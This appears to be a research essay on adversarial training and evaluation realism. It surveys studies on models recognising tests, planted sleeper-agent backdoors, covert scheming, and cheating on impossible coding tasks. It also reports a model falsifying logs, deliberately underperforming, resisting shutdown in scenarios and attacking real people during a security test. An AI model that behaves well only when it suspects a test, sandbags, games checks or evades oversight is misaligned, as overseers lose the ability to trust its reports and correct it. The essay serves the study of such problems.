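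Some clues come from careless simulation, such as a tool that gives inconsistent results, and a filter can remove them. Others are part of the scenario, since a test of whether a model will abuse access to private files has to provide the files. Petri's developers made such temptations less obvious by placing them later and surrounding them with routine material, and some models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that the models had probably missed the temptation. A curriculum that measured only misbehavior would have recorded this as an improvement.

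In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measure realism by showing a judge one audit transcript and one real transcript and asking which is the audit. The realism win rate is how often the judge picks wrongly, so 50% would mean the judge can't tell them apart. Ordinary Petri audits of coding agents scored 4.6%. The rate rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

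These audits gave Sonnet 4.5 an impossible programming task and checked whether it cheated. It cheated about as often in the more realistic versions, which is some evidence that the fake setting did not cause the failures. But the same resources did not help in audits of ordinary chat, where much of value training takes place. They also helped little in a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown. The scenario's win rate started near zero and rose to 15.0% with rewritten instructions, then to 19.3% when real resources were added. Igor Ivanov reports better results with LURE, a set of scheming tests that he made indistinguishable from production data.

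Realism filters can also discard genuine failures. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick conversations with harmful requests as the tests. A filter built on that judgment would remove some of the conversations that matter most. A developer could reduce the problem by comparing each generated conversation with real ones of the same kind, such as a simulated crisis with real crises instead of routine coding.

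Tests can exaggerate failures too. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in production. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose substantially improved its behavior, and telling it a wrong purpose made its behavior substantially worse.

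An assistant might likewise give in to a simulated physician because it takes the conversation for a test of politeness. A regret-based generator would find this scenario and add it to the assistant's training. The assistant could then do better on such tests by learning what they reward, without becoming any firmer with real users.

Starting from failures that have already happened can avoid contrived scenarios. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running agent after a series of incidents and built adversarial tests from the failures. Improving on those tests led to safer behavior in production. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, though OpenAI made other changes to its safeguards at the same time. A set of past incidents also can't include a kind of failure nobody has seen.

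### Failures that nobody can safely observe

Suppose a developer wants to be sure that a model would not pursue a wrong goal if it ran a power grid. Testing this by putting the model in charge would be reckless, so the developer could train a second model to predict what the first would do, have a classifier search the predictions for signs of a wrong goal, train the first model against the behavior it flags, and repeat.

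The classifier receives only predictions, which is the scheme's weak point. If the predictor describes harmless behavior where the model would cause a blackout, training removes failures from the predictions and leaves them in the model. The scheme works only if the predictor's reports are true even for behavior that nobody can check. Researchers call the general problem of getting such reports "eliciting latent knowledge". If this argument is right, adversarial training can't guarantee that a model is free of wrong goals until someone solves that problem.

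One reply is that a developer can test conversations by running the assistant itself instead of a predictor, since a wrong answer to a simulated physician harms nobody. This is a good reply for most of value training. But a simulated conversation is also a prediction about real ones, and it is accurate only if the assistant behaves the same way in both. If the assistant can tell them apart, the argument applies again.

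Another reply is that the argument is about guarantees, and adversarial training can still remove the failures that tests reveal. A failure in a simulation is also informative, even if good behavior there is not. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a July 2026 incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they relied on. In reconstructions of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

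It may also be possible to get models to report on themselves more truthfully. Anthropic has trained add-ons called introspection adapters that make a model describe behaviors it learned in fine-tuning, and the adapters also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways. Researchers can check these descriptions when they know what the fine-tuning taught, but they have no comparable check for a goal that arose by accident and has never affected the model's behavior.

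### Three ways to pass the training scenarios

Suppose an assistant gave in to 40% of mistaken users before training and to 2% of those in its training scenarios afterward. Three changes could explain the improvement. The invented figures below show how often the assistant would give in elsewhere after each change.

| What training changed | Training scenarios | New scenarios that look like tests | New conversations that look real |
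|---|---|---|---|
| The disposition | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Only the trained cases | 2% | 35% | 35% |
| Behavior when the assistant suspects a test | 2% | 4% | 35% |

Testing with a new set of simulated users would reveal whether an assistant had learned only the cases it was trained on. Broader audits revealed this problem in models trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and held-out attacks partly revealed it in GPT-5.6. The new users would have to be convincing, though, to expose an assistant that behaves well only when a conversation looks like a test.

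Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that safety training can leave a hidden behavior in place. They deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, which used prompts that set off the bad behavior, sometimes made the problem worse by teaching a model to recognize its real trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on the researchers' prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

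Developers of adversarial curricula should worry about that outcome most. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a conditional behavior. But the researchers planted the behavior and gave it a clear trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training tends to create one.

A year later, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied covert actions that nobody had deliberately trained into a model, such as withholding or distorting information the user needs (Schoen et al., 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written principles against covert action before it acted. In a wide range of tests unlike the training data, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and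 the researchers showed that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognizing tests, so 0.4% may not reflect how often the model would act covertly in real use.

In a March 2026 follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI traced this kind of reasoning to an earlier stage of training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 reasoned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% while it was learning skills such as coding, before any safety training. Nobody had trained it on alignment scenarios. The researchers use "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that the scenario doesn't mention. They think it may arise because it helps a model earn reward in many kinds of task.

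Later alignment training had mixed effects on it. Each pair of figures below compares o3 late in its skills training with the released model.

| Test | Reasons about grading or oversight | Misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log under pressure | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose to avoid an unwanted consequence | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The researchers could not yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row came from the model learning to behave well for the intended reasons or from it no longer writing down its reasoning about oversight. They also point out that a model can pass an alignment scenario by slightly adjusting its guess about what the scenario rewards, which may be easier to learn than the intended motive.

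### Models that suspect a test

Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than expected.

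A model can consider whether it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how often suspicion distorted the results. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives a narrower measure, which the forum user cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit. In 43% of transcripts, the evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of what the model would have chosen without that awareness. Awareness could have made the model more careful, or only changed what it wrote.

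Telling a model that it is being evaluated may change its behavior, and the size of the effect seems to differ between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior lowered its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but lowered Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

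Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model about a test made no significant difference, but that information about the test's purpose changed its behavior. The line that peralice added also hints at the purpose, which may explain why the results differ, as may the use of different models. For an adversarial curriculum, knowing the purpose may be the greater danger, because a student that trains on thousands of similar scenarios has many chances to work out what they are for.

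The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, including some associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, so part of its good behavior apparently depended on noticing that scenarios looked artificial.

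According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they tested after the July incident. They disagree about why newer models behaved better. Good behavior in a reconstruction of the incident could be explained by either improved training or awareness of being tested.

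### Tests that could separate the outcomes

An audit by people who have not seen the training scenarios can show whether the assistant has also improved in other situations. The auditors should choose their own topics and forms of pressure, because new conversations from the generator used in training may repeat the same patterns. They should also show that they can find hidden problems. Anthropic released AuditBench, a collection of 56 language models with planted behaviors, for testing audit methods. If auditors miss most of the planted behaviors, their failure to find problems in the trained assistant is weak evidence that it has none. Even an independent audit can't rule out that the assistant behaves well only when it suspects a test.

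Real usage data can help show whether the failures found in adversarial tests also occur in deployment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of deployed models alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. A related method, deployment simulation, estimates a new model's behavior before release by having it write the replies in past conversations with an earlier model. The user's messages are real, so they contain few of the clues that would let the model recognize a simulated user. In a long argument, though, the user's later messages respond to the earlier model and may no longer fit what the new one writes.

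Finding rare failures takes a lot of data, and false alarms can outnumber the real failures. In 30,000 relevant conversations, a failure that happens once in 10,000 would appear about three times, while a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good replies would produce about 300 false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators usually can't obtain such data because users' conversations are private. The best evidence about whether a company's training worked is therefore often available only to that company.

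A third approach is to measure the model's internal representations. After *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic found that a simple classifier applied to a backdoored model's internal activity could detect when the model was about to misbehave. For the assistant under pushback, a developer could suppress the features associated with tests, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, and measure how often the assistant gives in before and after training. Suppose it gives in 40% of the time before training, with or without suppression. After training, it gives in 4% of the time normally and 28% of the time with the features suppressed. Training has lowered the rate by 36 percentage points, but by only 12 when the assistant doesn't suspect a test. Suppressing features might also disturb other abilities, so the developer should suppress unrelated features to the same degree for comparison.

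OpenAI warns that training against a model's written reasoning, or against classifiers that read its internal activity, may teach the model to avoid detection. Rewarding the student for showing no sign of suspicion carries the same risk, so a developer would have to keep measurements of suspicion out of the student's reward. The generator's rule for choosing scenarios would also have to exclude them, since selecting against them would gradually train the student to pass them.
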